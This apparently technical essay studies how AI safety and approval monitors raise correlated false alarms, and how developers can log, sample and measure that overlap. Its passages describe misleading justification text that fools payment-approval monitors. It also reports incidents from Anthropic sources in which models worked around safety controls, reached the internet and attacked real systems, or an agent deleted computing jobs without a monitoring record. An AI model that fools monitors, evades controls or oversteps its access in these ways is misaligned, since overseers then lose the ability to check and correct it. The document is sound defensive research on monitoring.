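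In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested twelve monitors, each a small language model, that decided whether an AI agent's proposed payment should go through. The monitors came from four model families, and each checked the payment against one of three independent records, such as the supplier's invoice or the company's list of vendors. All twelve also read the agent's free-text justification for the payment. Misleading text in the justification made many monitors block the same correct payments, across model families and records. When Zanolini hid the justification, blocking fell to within five percentage points of its normal rate.

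The effect depended on the model as well as the text. Three leading closed models ignored the misleading text in all but one case, but the small models and the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 were susceptible to it. Stronger monitors may therefore share fewer false alarms of this kind, even when they all read the same field.

Zanolini also tested a way to handle the overlap. An ordinary vote-counting rule approves a payment if enough monitors approve it. The alternative, a source-counting rule, approves a payment if the monitors in favor have checked at least two different records between them. On new data, the source-counting rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and both stopped fraud equally well.

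The reason is how many approvals each rule needs. Four monitors read each record, so a forged record could get a fraudulent payment four approvals, and a simple vote must require at least five to be safe. Suppose misleading text makes eight monitors block a correct payment and the other four approve it. The vote blocks the payment. The source-counting rule lets it through if those four checked two different records, but fails if they all checked the same one, as happened in one of Zanolini's tests. Likewise, five alerts from monitors that read the same paragraph are weaker evidence of harm than two alerts from monitors that read different things.

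Missing text can have the same effect as misleading text. In one part of Yang's study, a DeepSeek judge reviewed 58 harmless cloud and network administration actions, once with a human-written description of each action and once without. It raised 5 false alarms with the descriptions and 13 without them. Yang warns that the descriptions partly gave away the right answer, so ordinary context would help less. Still, if a logging system cuts off the start of long conversations, every monitor that reads the shortened version misses any explanation there of why a request is harmless.

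Even monitors that share no flaw will raise some of the same false alarms if some exchanges are harder to judge than others. Yang credits this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who made it in 1985 about independently written computer programs. Suppose that 1% of harmless exchanges are hard, that each of two monitors has a 10% chance of firing on a hard one, and that neither ever fires on the rest. Each monitor's false-alarm rate is then 0.1%. If the monitors fire independently on hard exchanges, both fire on 1% of them, or 100 in every million harmless exchanges. If all harmless exchanges were equally likely to set off a monitor, two independent monitors with the same 0.1% rate would both fire on only one in a million.

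The studies disagree about how much overlap comes from difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. After the shuffle, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, which suggests that difficulty in this sense plays a small part. Yang instead measured difficulty by how many of the other monitors failed on the same action, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to it. Yang also describes an earlier study in which Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues examined seven defenses built around a single model. Failures were correlated in all fifteen measurable pairs, at 0.30 to 0.75, but almost all of the association disappeared when they compared prompts of similar difficulty.

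Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two measures define difficulty. A question may be easy for people but hard for every language model. Kohli's measure would not count it as difficult. Yang's would, but it can't distinguish a hard case from a weakness that all the models happen to share. The distinction hardly matters for the false-alarm budget, since the monitors raise false alarms together either way. It matters when a developer decides whether to replace a monitor, because a new one will have trouble with the same exchanges if they are inherently hard.

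Improving a monitor can make its misses more correlated with those of other monitors. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but their misses became more strongly correlated with the judges'. The new rules mostly caught actions that the judges already caught, so the judges also missed a larger share of the actions that the rules still missed.

### Shared weights and context in self-assessment

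Some monitors use the same model and input as the system they check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. A short added instruction prompts Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

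A monitor that has Claude assess its own conversations might add almost nothing. If Claude mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one when it replies, it will probably make the same mistake when it assesses the conversation, which now includes its refusal. If it fails to recognize a harmful request when it replies, it may miss it again.

Self-assessment has been useful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. One plausible reason is that the model assesses every kind of conversation and can report harms for which nobody has yet trained a classifier.

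The 78% measures agreement with another monitor and includes any harmless conversations that both wrongly flag, so it doesn't show how many of their false alarms coincide. But the misuse that only self-assessment found is good evidence against dropping a monitor merely because it shares a model and an input with others. Zhang and colleagues add that self-assessment has helped them improve their other classifiers. If it supplied some of the training labels, it may also have made the classifiers' false alarms more alike.

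### One monitor triggering another

The causes described so far would make false alarms overlap even if each monitor ran alone, but monitors can also affect one another. A probe that takes little compute may send an exchange to a prompted model with a warning that it looks suspicious, and the warning may make the model more likely to flag it. A filter may replace a reply with a refusal, and a monitor that reads the whole conversation may then give it a higher score for harmful requests because of the refusal. A blocked user may rephrase the question several times and set off more alerts with each attempt.

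Suppose a probe fires on 1,000 of a million harmless exchanges and sends each one to a prompted model. If the prompted model would flag 50 of the 1,000 without the probe's warning but flags 300 when given it, the warning has caused 250 of the 300 cases in which both monitors fire. The total number of flagged exchanges is still 1,000, because the prompted model receives only exchanges the probe flagged. But reviewers have more alerts to read, and they may wrongly take the second alert as independent confirmation of the first.

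When one monitor changes what the next one reads, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of layered safeguards, it can also trigger that monitor and increase the number of flagged exchanges. Retries have a similar effect, since each new attempt by a blocked user may add another flagged exchange with the same cause.

The clearest sign in a log that one monitor is influencing another is that the second fires shortly after the first and hardly ever fires alone. This pattern doesn't prove influence, because it also appears when a developer runs the second monitor only on exchanges that the first has flagged. The developer can test for influence by giving the second monitor the original exchange without the first one's warning, refusal or edits. If it no longer fires, the overlap came from the way the monitors were connected, and changing the base model or the training data would not remove it.

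Yang's experiment largely avoided this problem because each monitor saw only the text of the proposed action. The correlations it found therefore can't come from one monitor reading another's verdict. In a live service, those correlations could add to any overlap caused by connections between monitors.

### Shared misses and shared false alarms

Most of these studies don't measure the false alarms of deployed monitors. Kohli's judges sorted sentence pairs, and Scarinci and colleagues' judges checked product descriptions. Gorbett and colleagues studied claims that two models wrongly accepted. Yang's task is the closest to monitoring, but its correlations concern dangerous actions that the monitors failed to stop.

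Correlated misses do not imply correlated false alarms, because misses occur on harmful exchanges and false alarms on harmless ones. For example, two monitors may both miss requests that use a new slang term for a drug, while one raises false alarms about computer code and the other about medicine. Two monitors can also catch different attacks but both raise false alarms on questions about fatal doses.

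In Zanolini's results, false alarms spread more widely than wrong approvals within the same set of monitors. Only monitors that had read the same false record wrongly approved a fraudulent payment, but monitors that had read different records wrongly blocked a correct one. A developer who had measured only the wrong approvals would have greatly underestimated how many monitors could raise a false alarm together. However, these errors came from deliberate attempts to mislead the monitors, and ordinary traffic may produce a different pattern.

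False alarms also seem to be less stable than misses. In Yang's newer collection of verdicts, the DeepSeek judge had a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, down from 8.5% in an older collection, while its miss rate stayed at about 8%. Another judge raised 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in another, although the records listed the same model version for both. Yang had changed how the tasks were delivered. An estimate of overlap from one set-up may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same models.

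Karne's test on WildChat prompts is more direct evidence because it measured false alarms on harmless traffic. The overlap in the pair described earlier corresponds to a phi coefficient of about 0.19, half the average that Kohli found between judges' errors. However, a single selected pair is weak evidence.

In Yang's main results, three judges from one vendor raised 16, 4 and 18 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions. Together they flagged between 18 and 38 different actions, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. The correlation between their misses isn't enough to work out the exact number.

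## Collecting alert logs that can show overlap

To count how many harmless exchanges a group of monitors flags, a developer needs each monitor's results on the same exchanges, including those it did not flag. A log kept for reviewers may contain only alerts, because reviewers act on those. A developer cannot use such a log to calculate a false-alarm rate or to determine whether two monitors fire together more often than expected by chance.

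Suppose a log holds 1,000 alerts from each of two monitors, and both monitors flagged 100 of the same exchanges. Whether that overlap shows correlation depends on how many exchanges they read. If they read 10,000, each flagged 10% of them, and two independent monitors would also have flagged about 100 of the same exchanges, so these monitors are uncorrelated. If they read a million, each flagged 0.1%, and independent monitors would have had about one flagged exchange in common, so these monitors are strongly correlated.

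Published rates need a known denominator too. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). To estimate the rate across all completions, one would also need to know which ones Anthropic monitored and how it chose them.

### What to record

The log needs an entry for every monitor on every exchange in the sample, whether or not the monitor fired.

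| What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Exchange identifier | Lets the developer match the monitors' verdicts and count each flagged exchange once |
| Score, even if it is below the threshold | Shows which exchanges would set off an alert at a looser threshold |
| Threshold and monitor version | Separates verdicts from before and after a change |
| Whether the monitor ran, and if not, why | Distinguishes a silent monitor from an absent one |
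| Probability that the monitor would read the exchange | Allows the developer to correct for uneven sampling |
| Account and time | Helps to group alerts that have a common cause |
| The text the monitor received | Reveals cut-off conversations, or warnings from another monitor |

The version recorded in the log has to cover the monitor's instructions and settings as well as its base model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal monitors flagged 0.3% of the traffic it read early in the internal use of Mythos Preview, and 1% after the company switched to a version that reasons before giving a verdict. The traffic may also have changed, but a log without version numbers would produce a single blended rate that was wrong for both versions.

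The scores take up little space. Ten monitors on a million exchanges a day produce ten million entries, or about a gigabyte if each takes 100 bytes. Storing the text is harder, because customers may not allow it. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary. The developer can't run a new monitor on text that has been deleted, so every monitor has to score the sample before then.

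### When one monitor decides what another reads

Running every monitor on everything can be too expensive, so developers often use a cheap monitor to select what goes to an expensive one. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page described a plan in which a small model would scan the traffic and trigger a stronger one if anything looked suspicious.

Running a second monitor only on the exchanges that the first one flags saves money but distorts the log. Suppose monitor A reads a million harmless exchanges and flags 10,000 of them. Monitor B reads only those 10,000 and flags 3,000. All of B's alerts coincide with A's, so B seems to raise no false alarms of its own. But B never read the other 990,000 exchanges, so nobody knows how many of them it would have flagged.

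To estimate how often B would fire on the 990,000 exchanges that A did not flag, the developer can run B on a random 1% of them, or 9,900. Suppose B fires on 70. Each of these alerts counts as 100, because B had a 1 in 100 chance of reading that exchange, so B would have fired on about 7,000 of the exchanges that A did not flag. Alerts on exchanges that A flagged count once each, because B read all of those.

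| How the developer counts | B's alerts | Share that coincide with A's | Exchanges that A or B flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only exchanges that A flagged | 3,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| With the random sample, unweighted | 3,070 | 98% | 10,070 |
| With the random sample, weighted | 10,000 | 30% | 17,000 |

Adding a random sample hardly helps unless the developer weights it. To weight it, the developer counts each alert as 1 divided by the probability that the monitor would read that exchange, and adds up the results. The estimate of 7,000 is still rough, with a 95% range of about 5,400 to 8,600, because the random variation in 70 alerts is about √70, or 8.4. A sample four times as large would halve that uncertainty.

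The first row is correct for the service as it runs now, where B reads only the exchanges that A flags. It is misleading if the developer is considering running B on all traffic, or loosening A's threshold so that B reads more.

A developer who samples exchanges for several monitors should use the same sample for all of them. If two monitors each score a separate random 1% of a million exchanges, only about 100 exchanges will have a score from both. If they share one 1% sample, all 10,000 exchanges in it will have both scores, and each monitor will still score only 10,000 exchanges. The monitors should also receive the same text, including any reply that one of them blocked.

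Anthropic (2026) used a two-stage search of about 481 million stored transcripts to look for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and attacked real systems. The first stage looked for signs such as web addresses and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This is a sensible way to find a few serious incidents, but Claude reviewed less than 2% of the transcripts, so its verdicts would give a poor estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm on the whole collection.

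### Anthropic's internal monitoring pipeline

In Anthropic's pipeline for checking its staff's AI agents, sampling is uneven and one monitor feeds another. In April 2026 the pipeline had two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6. The completion-only monitor reads what the model wrote, including its reasoning. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads what the model was responding to. Anthropic gives the following sampling rates for most internal users. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

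| Internal traffic | Completion-only monitor | Prompt-and-completion monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common agent scaffolds | All completions with extended thinking | 25% of those in which the model takes an action through a tool |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of completions with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Already read | All |

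The completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read, and the other monitor flagged 1%. If both rates applied to the same traffic, the two monitors together would flag between 1.2% and 2.2% of it, depending on how much their flags overlap. The raw log would make that overlap look larger than it is.

Out of a million completions from the common scaffolds, all of which both monitors are eligible to read, the completion-only monitor flags 12,000. Suppose the other monitor would flag 10,000 if it read everything, including 4,000 of those 12,000. It reads all 12,000 completions flagged by the first monitor, so it finds all 4,000, but it reads only a quarter of the rest, so it finds about 1,500 of its other 6,000. The log then contains 5,500 of its flags, 73% of which overlap with the completion-only monitor's, although the true share is 40%. Counting each of the 1,500 four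 times restores the correct figures. The 4,000 is invented, but the log would overstate any partial overlap.

The other traffic is much harder to measure. If Anthropic draws the 5% and 0.2% samples independently, they share only about 100 exchanges per million. At a 1% flag rate, the prompt-and-completion monitor would flag about one of those. If Anthropic drew the smaller sample from within the larger one, both monitors would run on the same 2,000 exchanges per million, giving about 20 flags to study with no extra computing.

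Sampling single actions also overrepresents long sessions. If a monitor has a 25% chance of reading each action, independently of the others, it reads at least one action in 94% of ten-action sessions but in only 25% of one-action sessions. A developer who wants a rate per session has to correct for this by weighting the sessions, or sample whole sessions at random.

Second-stage filters run after the monitors and remove common kinds of false positive. For the prompt-and-completion monitor, the filter discards 95% of flags. At a 1% flag rate, that leaves about 500 flags per million completions. Software then summarizes the most worrying ones, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. The developer should measure overlap between false alarms on the first-stage scores rather than on the researchers' cases, because a false alarm that both monitors raise repeatedly is the kind that a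 filter for common false positives would remove.

By August, the prompt-and-completion monitor ran on Opus 4.8 while the other monitor still ran on Opus 4.6, so their overlap may have changed since April. The sampling rates were mostly the same, and people still reviewed about 50 trajectories a week. ai.rud.is lists the 0.02% sample as inconsistent, which makes rates hard to estimate because the weight of each sampled item depends on its sampling probability. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that quotes the monitoring section at length, reports that the second stage reduced false positives about 185-fold.

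The pipeline also left out some non-coding use in August, though Anthropic logged most of it. Weighting cannot correct for traffic that had no chance of being monitored, but the developer can later run the monitors on a random sample of any text it stored. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. Flag rates from before and after that change cover different traffic, so they could differ even if the monitors stayed the same.

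### Separating false alarms from real harm

Like harmful exchanges that slip into a benign reference set, real harm in logged traffic can make good monitors seem to share false alarms.

Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that two monitors each catch 90% of the harmful exchanges and fire on 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the monitors are independent within each group, the expected counts are as follows.

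| Which monitors fire | Exchanges | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 82 | 81 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1,008 | 9 | 999 |
| Only the second | 1,008 | 9 | 999 |
| Neither | 997,902 | 1 | 997,901 |

Each monitor raises 1,090 alerts over the million exchanges, and 82 exchanges set off both monitors. Only one of those 82 was harmless. If the alerts were scattered at random, about one exchange would set off both. A developer who saw 82 and assumed that nearly all of them were false alarms, as is true of each monitor's alerts taken separately, would wrongly conclude that the monitors' false alarms overlap heavily.

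The developer can fix this by having people read a sample of exchanges from each firing pattern and estimate what share is harmless. In this example, they could read all 82 exchanges that set off both monitors and 200 from each single-monitor group. Each exchange in the single-monitor samples would represent about five from its group. Ten monitors have 1,024 possible firing patterns, but most will occur rarely or never, and the developer can combine rare patterns in which the same number of monitors fired.

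Reviewers should also read some unflagged exchanges, because those just below a threshold will be the next to raise alerts if the developer loosens it. Checking them hardly affects the current false-alarm rates, since even 100 undetected harmful exchanges would change the number of harmless ones by only 0.01%. Part of the sample should come from scores close to the threshold, and part from all unflagged traffic at random. The random part cannot show that misses are rare. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged exchanges and find no harm, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged traffic, or nearly 3,000 exchanges in the example, could still be harmful at the usual 95% confidence.

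Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check whether Claude models used as graders and monitors were overlooking misconduct by Mythos Preview. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not rely on a model's score. Only the random sample would be suitable for estimating rates, because a text search finds only transcripts that contain the chosen words.

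Reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed training environments in use for too long. If reviewers wrongly label 5% of the 81 harmful exchanges in the top row as harmless, they add about four cases to the one real shared false alarm, and the developer would estimate five times the true overlap. A second person should therefore read every exchange that several monitors flagged and the first reviewer called harmless. Hiding which monitors fired also helps, since a reviewer who knows that five did may be more likely to see harm. Some exchanges will remain uncertain, and the developer can calculate the overlap once with those counted as harmless and once without them.

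### Missing records that look like silence

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and the recording of flags. In a log that contains only alerts, those eleven months would have looked as if the classifiers had found nothing wrong.

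Treating missing records as silence biases both the false-alarm rates and the overlap. If a monitor was off for half the traffic and the developer counts it as silent there, its measured false-alarm rate and its measured rate of co-firing with any other monitor will both be half their true values. The developer should leave those exchanges out of the calculation or run the monitor on them afterward.

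Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could later run a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors and staff had written. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read all of the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. An estimate of the share of false alarms among the 62 and the 378 combined would have to count each of the 30 sampled transcripts about 13 times.

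The search was a reasonable check for misuse, but it cannot replace the missing log for measuring overlap. Sonnet 5 with a prompt is a different monitor from the classifiers that should have run, and it may raise different false alarms. To recover the missing verdicts, Anthropic would have to run the original classifiers on the stored text, using the versions and thresholds in place at the time.

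Even that is impossible where a developer has kept no record. In another case that ai.rud.is describes, an agent deleted many computing jobs while working for an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know that records are missing. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to find them missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which was discovered only after staff began collecting material for an outside review.

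*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering blog's commentary on the August report, suggests several precautions. The setting that turns off blocking should not affect logging. An automatic check should compare the number of requests entering the system with the number of records coming out, so that a gap raises an alarm within hours instead of after eleven months. The developer should also send known violations through the monitors at regular intervals to confirm that the monitors still flag them. To measure overlap, the developer has to mark these test exchanges in the log and exclude them from the rates, because every working monitor is supposed to flag them.

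## Measuring how often monitors fire together

After running every monitor on the same harmless exchanges, a developer can group the exchanges by which monitors fired. Suppose monitors A and B each fire on 1,000 of a million harmless exchanges, including 400 on which both fire.

| | B fires | B stays silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fires | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| A stays silent | 600 | 998,400 | 999,000 |
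| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Together the monitors flag 1,600 exchanges, a combined false-alarm rate of 0.16%. These counts fully describe the overlap at the current thresholds. Statisticians can summarize them as a single number in many ways, and the results can look very different.

### Overlap statistics for two monitors

| Statistic | Calculation | Value | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
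| Conditional co-firing | 400 / 1,000 | 40% | How often B fires when A does |
| Lift | 400 / 1 | 400 | How many times more often both fire than independent monitors would |
| Jaccard overlap | 400 / 1,600 | 25% | The share of flagged exchanges on which both fire |
| Phi coefficient | (400 × 998,400 − 600 × 600) / (1,000 × 999,000) | 0.40 | How close the monitors come to flagging exactly the same exchanges |
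| Odds ratio | (400 × 998,400) / (600 × 600) | about 1,109 | How much higher the odds of B firing are when A fires |

Conditional co-firing is the most useful of these measures for a false-alarm budget. If 40% of B's false alarms fall on exchanges that A also flags, running B alongside A adds the other 60%, or 600 flagged exchanges. The Jaccard overlap is more useful for planning reviews, because it gives the share of cases that reach a reviewer with two alerts.

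Lift is a good check for whether any dependence exists, but it exaggerates the overlap between monitors that rarely fire. For two monitors with the same false-alarm rate, the maximum lift is 1 divided by that rate, which is 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Karne's pair of monitors shared about a fifth of their false alarms at a 1% rate, for a lift of about 20. Sharing the same fraction at a 0.1% rate would give a lift of about 200. Lifts are therefore comparable only between pairs with similar false-alarm rates.

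The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. When A fires, the odds that B fires are 400 to 600. When A is silent, they are 600 to 998,400. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1,109. That number means little to most readers, but Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) explain in *Measuring Dependence between Events* that it stays the same when a whole row or column of the table is multiplied by a constant. Suppose the developer runs B on everything A flags but on only 1% of the rest. The row where A is silent shrinks to 6 and 9,984, and the odds ratio is still 1,109. Phi, calculated on the same unweighted log, rises from 0.40 to 0.61. The odds ratio is therefore useful for checking a log with this kind of selection bias, though the developer still needs weights to estimate the combined rate.

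Yule's *Q* rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1. It is a poor choice for monitors because it is close to 1 for almost any overlap between rare alerts. For A and B it is 0.998, and it would still be 0.984 if they fired together on only 100 exchanges instead of 400.

### Monitors with unequal false-alarm rates

Suppose B instead fires on only 100 exchanges, all of them among A's 1,000. B then flags nothing that A doesn't already flag, yet phi falls from 0.40 to 0.32. A developer who used phi to look for redundant monitors would conclude that B had become less redundant.

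Phi can reach 1 only if both monitors have the same false-alarm rate. If the higher rate is *p* and the lower is *q*, its maximum is

√(*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *q*))),

which is close to √(*q*/*p*) when both rates are low. With one rate ten times the other, phi cannot exceed about 0.32, even if every alarm from the stricter monitor coincides with one from the other.

Pohle and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 197 recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, which looks weak. Cole's coefficient, which divides the excess overlap by the largest excess that the two rates allow, is 0.83. For monitors with a positive correlation, the formula is

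(*P*(both fire) − *pq*) / (*q* − *pq*).

This measure gives 0.40 for the original A and B, and 1 when A fires every time B does. When alerts are rare, it is almost the same as the share of the stricter monitor's alarms that the other monitor also raises. Gorbett and colleagues made an equivalent correction by dividing phi by its maximum, which raised the average correlation between the errors of one type of probe from 0.28 to 0.36.

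Pohle and colleagues recommend against ever using phi to measure dependence. That seems too strict for this purpose, because phi and the two false-alarm rates together give the exact number of joint firings. But phi alone is easy to misread. A simple alternative is to report the share of each monitor's alarms that coincide with the other's. In the example, 10% of A's alarms coincide with B's and 100% of B's coincide with A's, so B is clearly the redundant monitor.

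Small samples can also leave phi undefined. *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing correlation measures, notes that this happens if either variable never changes. A monitor with a 0.01% false-alarm rate has a 61% chance of raising no false alarm in 5,000 harmless exchanges, in which case the developer can't calculate phi for any pair that includes it. Recording phi as zero for those pairs would wrongly suggest evidence of independence.

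### Correlation between the underlying scores

The tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two monitors' scores are related, using only whether each monitor fired. It assumes that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each score has a bell curve and a single correlation describes how they move together. The developer finds the correlation that would produce the observed number of joint firings. For A and B, whose thresholds are each 3.09 standard deviations above the average, a correlation of about 0.88 would produce joint firings on 400 exchanges.

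The same table therefore gives a phi of 0.40 and a tetrachoric correlation of 0.88. Phi describes the alerts themselves, while the tetrachoric correlation describes the underlying scores and assumes they are jointly normal, which may not hold. Moss and Grønneberg (2023), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, show that if nothing restricts the shape of each score's distribution, the same yes/no data are compatible with any correlation between −1 and 1.

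Checking that typical scores look normal isn't enough either. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024) compares a bivariate normal distribution to another distribution that has the same correlation, 0.9. The two look similar in the center but diverge toward the tails, where a monitor's alerts lie.

The assumption matters when a developer loosens thresholds. For example, a developer might raise the false-alarm rates of A and B from 0.1% to 1% each. If the scores are bivariate normal with a correlation of 0.88, about half of each monitor's alarms will coincide with the other's, and the combined rate will be about 1.5%. But if the 400 joint firings came from a phrase that always sets off both monitors, no further exchanges contain it, and all other alarms are independent, only about 5% of each monitor's alarms will coincide with the other's. The combined rate will then be about 1.95%.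 A developer that logs scores below the threshold can measure the overlap by applying the looser thresholds to the logged scores and counting the joint firings.

### How certain the estimate is

If the 400 joint firings are independent of one another, the count varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √400 = 20, or 5% of the total. The 95% range is about 360 to 440.

Joint firings are often not independent, because one customer may send the same kind of harmless but alarming text hundreds of times. Suppose the 400 joint firings in a log of a million exchanges came from 12 customers, with about 33 each. The error in the estimate then depends on the number of customers, which is easy to overlook in such a large log. The relative error is about 1/√12, or 29%, and the 95% range is roughly 170 to 630.

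To allow for this, the developer can resample by account, a method that statisticians call the cluster bootstrap:

1. List every account in the log, including those that never set off a monitor.
2. Draw accounts at random until the draw is as long as the list, returning each account to the pool after drawing it. Some accounts will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Take all the exchanges of each drawn account, once for each time it appears, and recalculate the rates and overlap statistics.
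4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the range.

The developer needs to include the accounts without alerts when resampling. If the developer resampled only the dozen accounts behind the joint firings, and each had contributed the same number, every draw would give the original 400 and the estimate would seem to have no error.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehavior in language models, uses this method with 10,000 resamples. Its rule is to resample "the cluster and never the row", because resampling related rows separately makes the results look too precise. For one set of 670 model outputs from 52 prompts, the researchers had kept only the overall rate. They calculated the range as if they had 52 observations, which made it about 3.6 times as wide as it would have been with 670. A developer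 that knows how many accounts produced its alerts, but no longer knows which alerts came from which account, could use the same cautious calculation.

Kohli resampled individual sentence pairs and found a 95% range of 2.07 to 2.31 for the panel's effective number of votes. Resampling individual items is reasonable when the test items were sampled separately, but in a log full of repeated templates it would give a range that is far too narrow.

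To resample by account, the developer must link exchanges from the same account. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021) points out this requirement for experiments that try to avoid storing personal data. A scrambled identifier is enough if it stays the same throughout the log.

The method also works poorly when one account dominates. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analyzing grouped data, warns about cases where one or two groups differ greatly from the rest. If one account produced 200 of the 400 joint firings, it would be missing from about 37% of the resamples and appear at least twice in 26%. The resampled counts would bunch around 200, 400 and 600, depending mainly on how often that account was drawn. Reporting the overlap with and without the account would be more informative.

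Alarms from different accounts can also share a cause, such as a prompt template that a software vendor supplies to a dozen customers. Resampling by account wrongly treats those customers as independent. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) develops a method for data grouped in two ways at once, such as by account and by template, but it assumes that the group sizes are not too unequal. If one template causes nearly all the overlap, resampling can't show how often another such template will appear, because the developer has observed only one.

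### Three or more monitors

Individual and pairwise false-alarm rates determine the combined rate for two monitors, but not for three. Suppose A, B and C each fire on 1,000 harmless exchanges, and every pair fires together on 400. The monitors raise 3,000 alerts in total. Subtracting 400 for each of the three pairs leaves 1,800, but this omits any exchange that set off all three monitors, so the developer has to add those back. There could be anywhere from 0 to 400 of them, so the monitors could flag anywhere from 1,800 to 2,200 exchanges with the same individual and pairwise rates.

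The range is wider with more monitors. In the ten-monitor example, each monitor has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, every pair fires together on 0.08% of exchanges, and the combined rate is 0.28%. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) gives Dawson and Sankoff's formula for the lowest combined rate possible with given totals of single and pairwise rates. For these monitors, that minimum is about 0.122%. The table shows three patterns with the same single and pairwise rates.

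| Pattern of false alarms per million exchanges | Flagged exchanges | Combined rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten monitors fire on 800; each also fires alone on 200 | 2,800 | 0.28% |
| 1,250 contain a trigger, and each monitor independently fires on 80% of those | 1,250 | 0.125% |
| Eight monitors fire on 1,000 and nine fire on 222, in evenly mixed combinations | 1,222 | 0.122% |

A developer could not tell from pairwise correlations alone whether the combined rate was 0.28% or less than half that. Counting how many monitors fire on each flagged exchange would show the difference. In the pattern with 2,800 flagged exchanges, most have a single alert, while in the other two patterns nearly all have at least six.

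Pairwise figures determine the combined alert rate much more precisely when alerts are rare and every pair of monitors is independent. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) studies events that are independent in pairs but may be dependent in larger groups. For ten such monitors at 0.1% each, the combined rate must lie between 0.9955% and 0.9991%, which is precise enough for any practical budget. The uncertainty is large only when the pairs overlap heavily.

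### An upper limit from pairwise rates

Sometimes pairwise rates are all that a developer has. Different teams may have compared different pairs of monitors, or a new monitor may have run alongside only one of the existing ones. A formula by Hunter and Worsley then gives an upper limit on the combined rate:

combined rate ≤ sum of the single rates − sum of the joint rates along a spanning tree.

A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the monitors without forming a loop, so ten monitors need nine links. The formula follows from starting with one monitor and adding the others one at a time along the links. Each new monitor links to a neighbor already in the group, so any exchange that sets off both has already been flagged. The new monitor therefore adds at most its own rate minus its joint rate with that neighbor to the group's combined rate.

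In the ten-monitor example, every pair has the same joint rate, so any tree gives

1.0% − 9 × 0.08% = 0.28%.

In this case, this is the actual combined rate, because each monitor after the first repeats the same 800 exchanges and adds 200 new ones. For the other two patterns in the table, the limit is still 0.28%, more than twice the actual rate. The limit is never below the combined rate if the single and joint rates are correct, so a developer can safely use it to check a budget.

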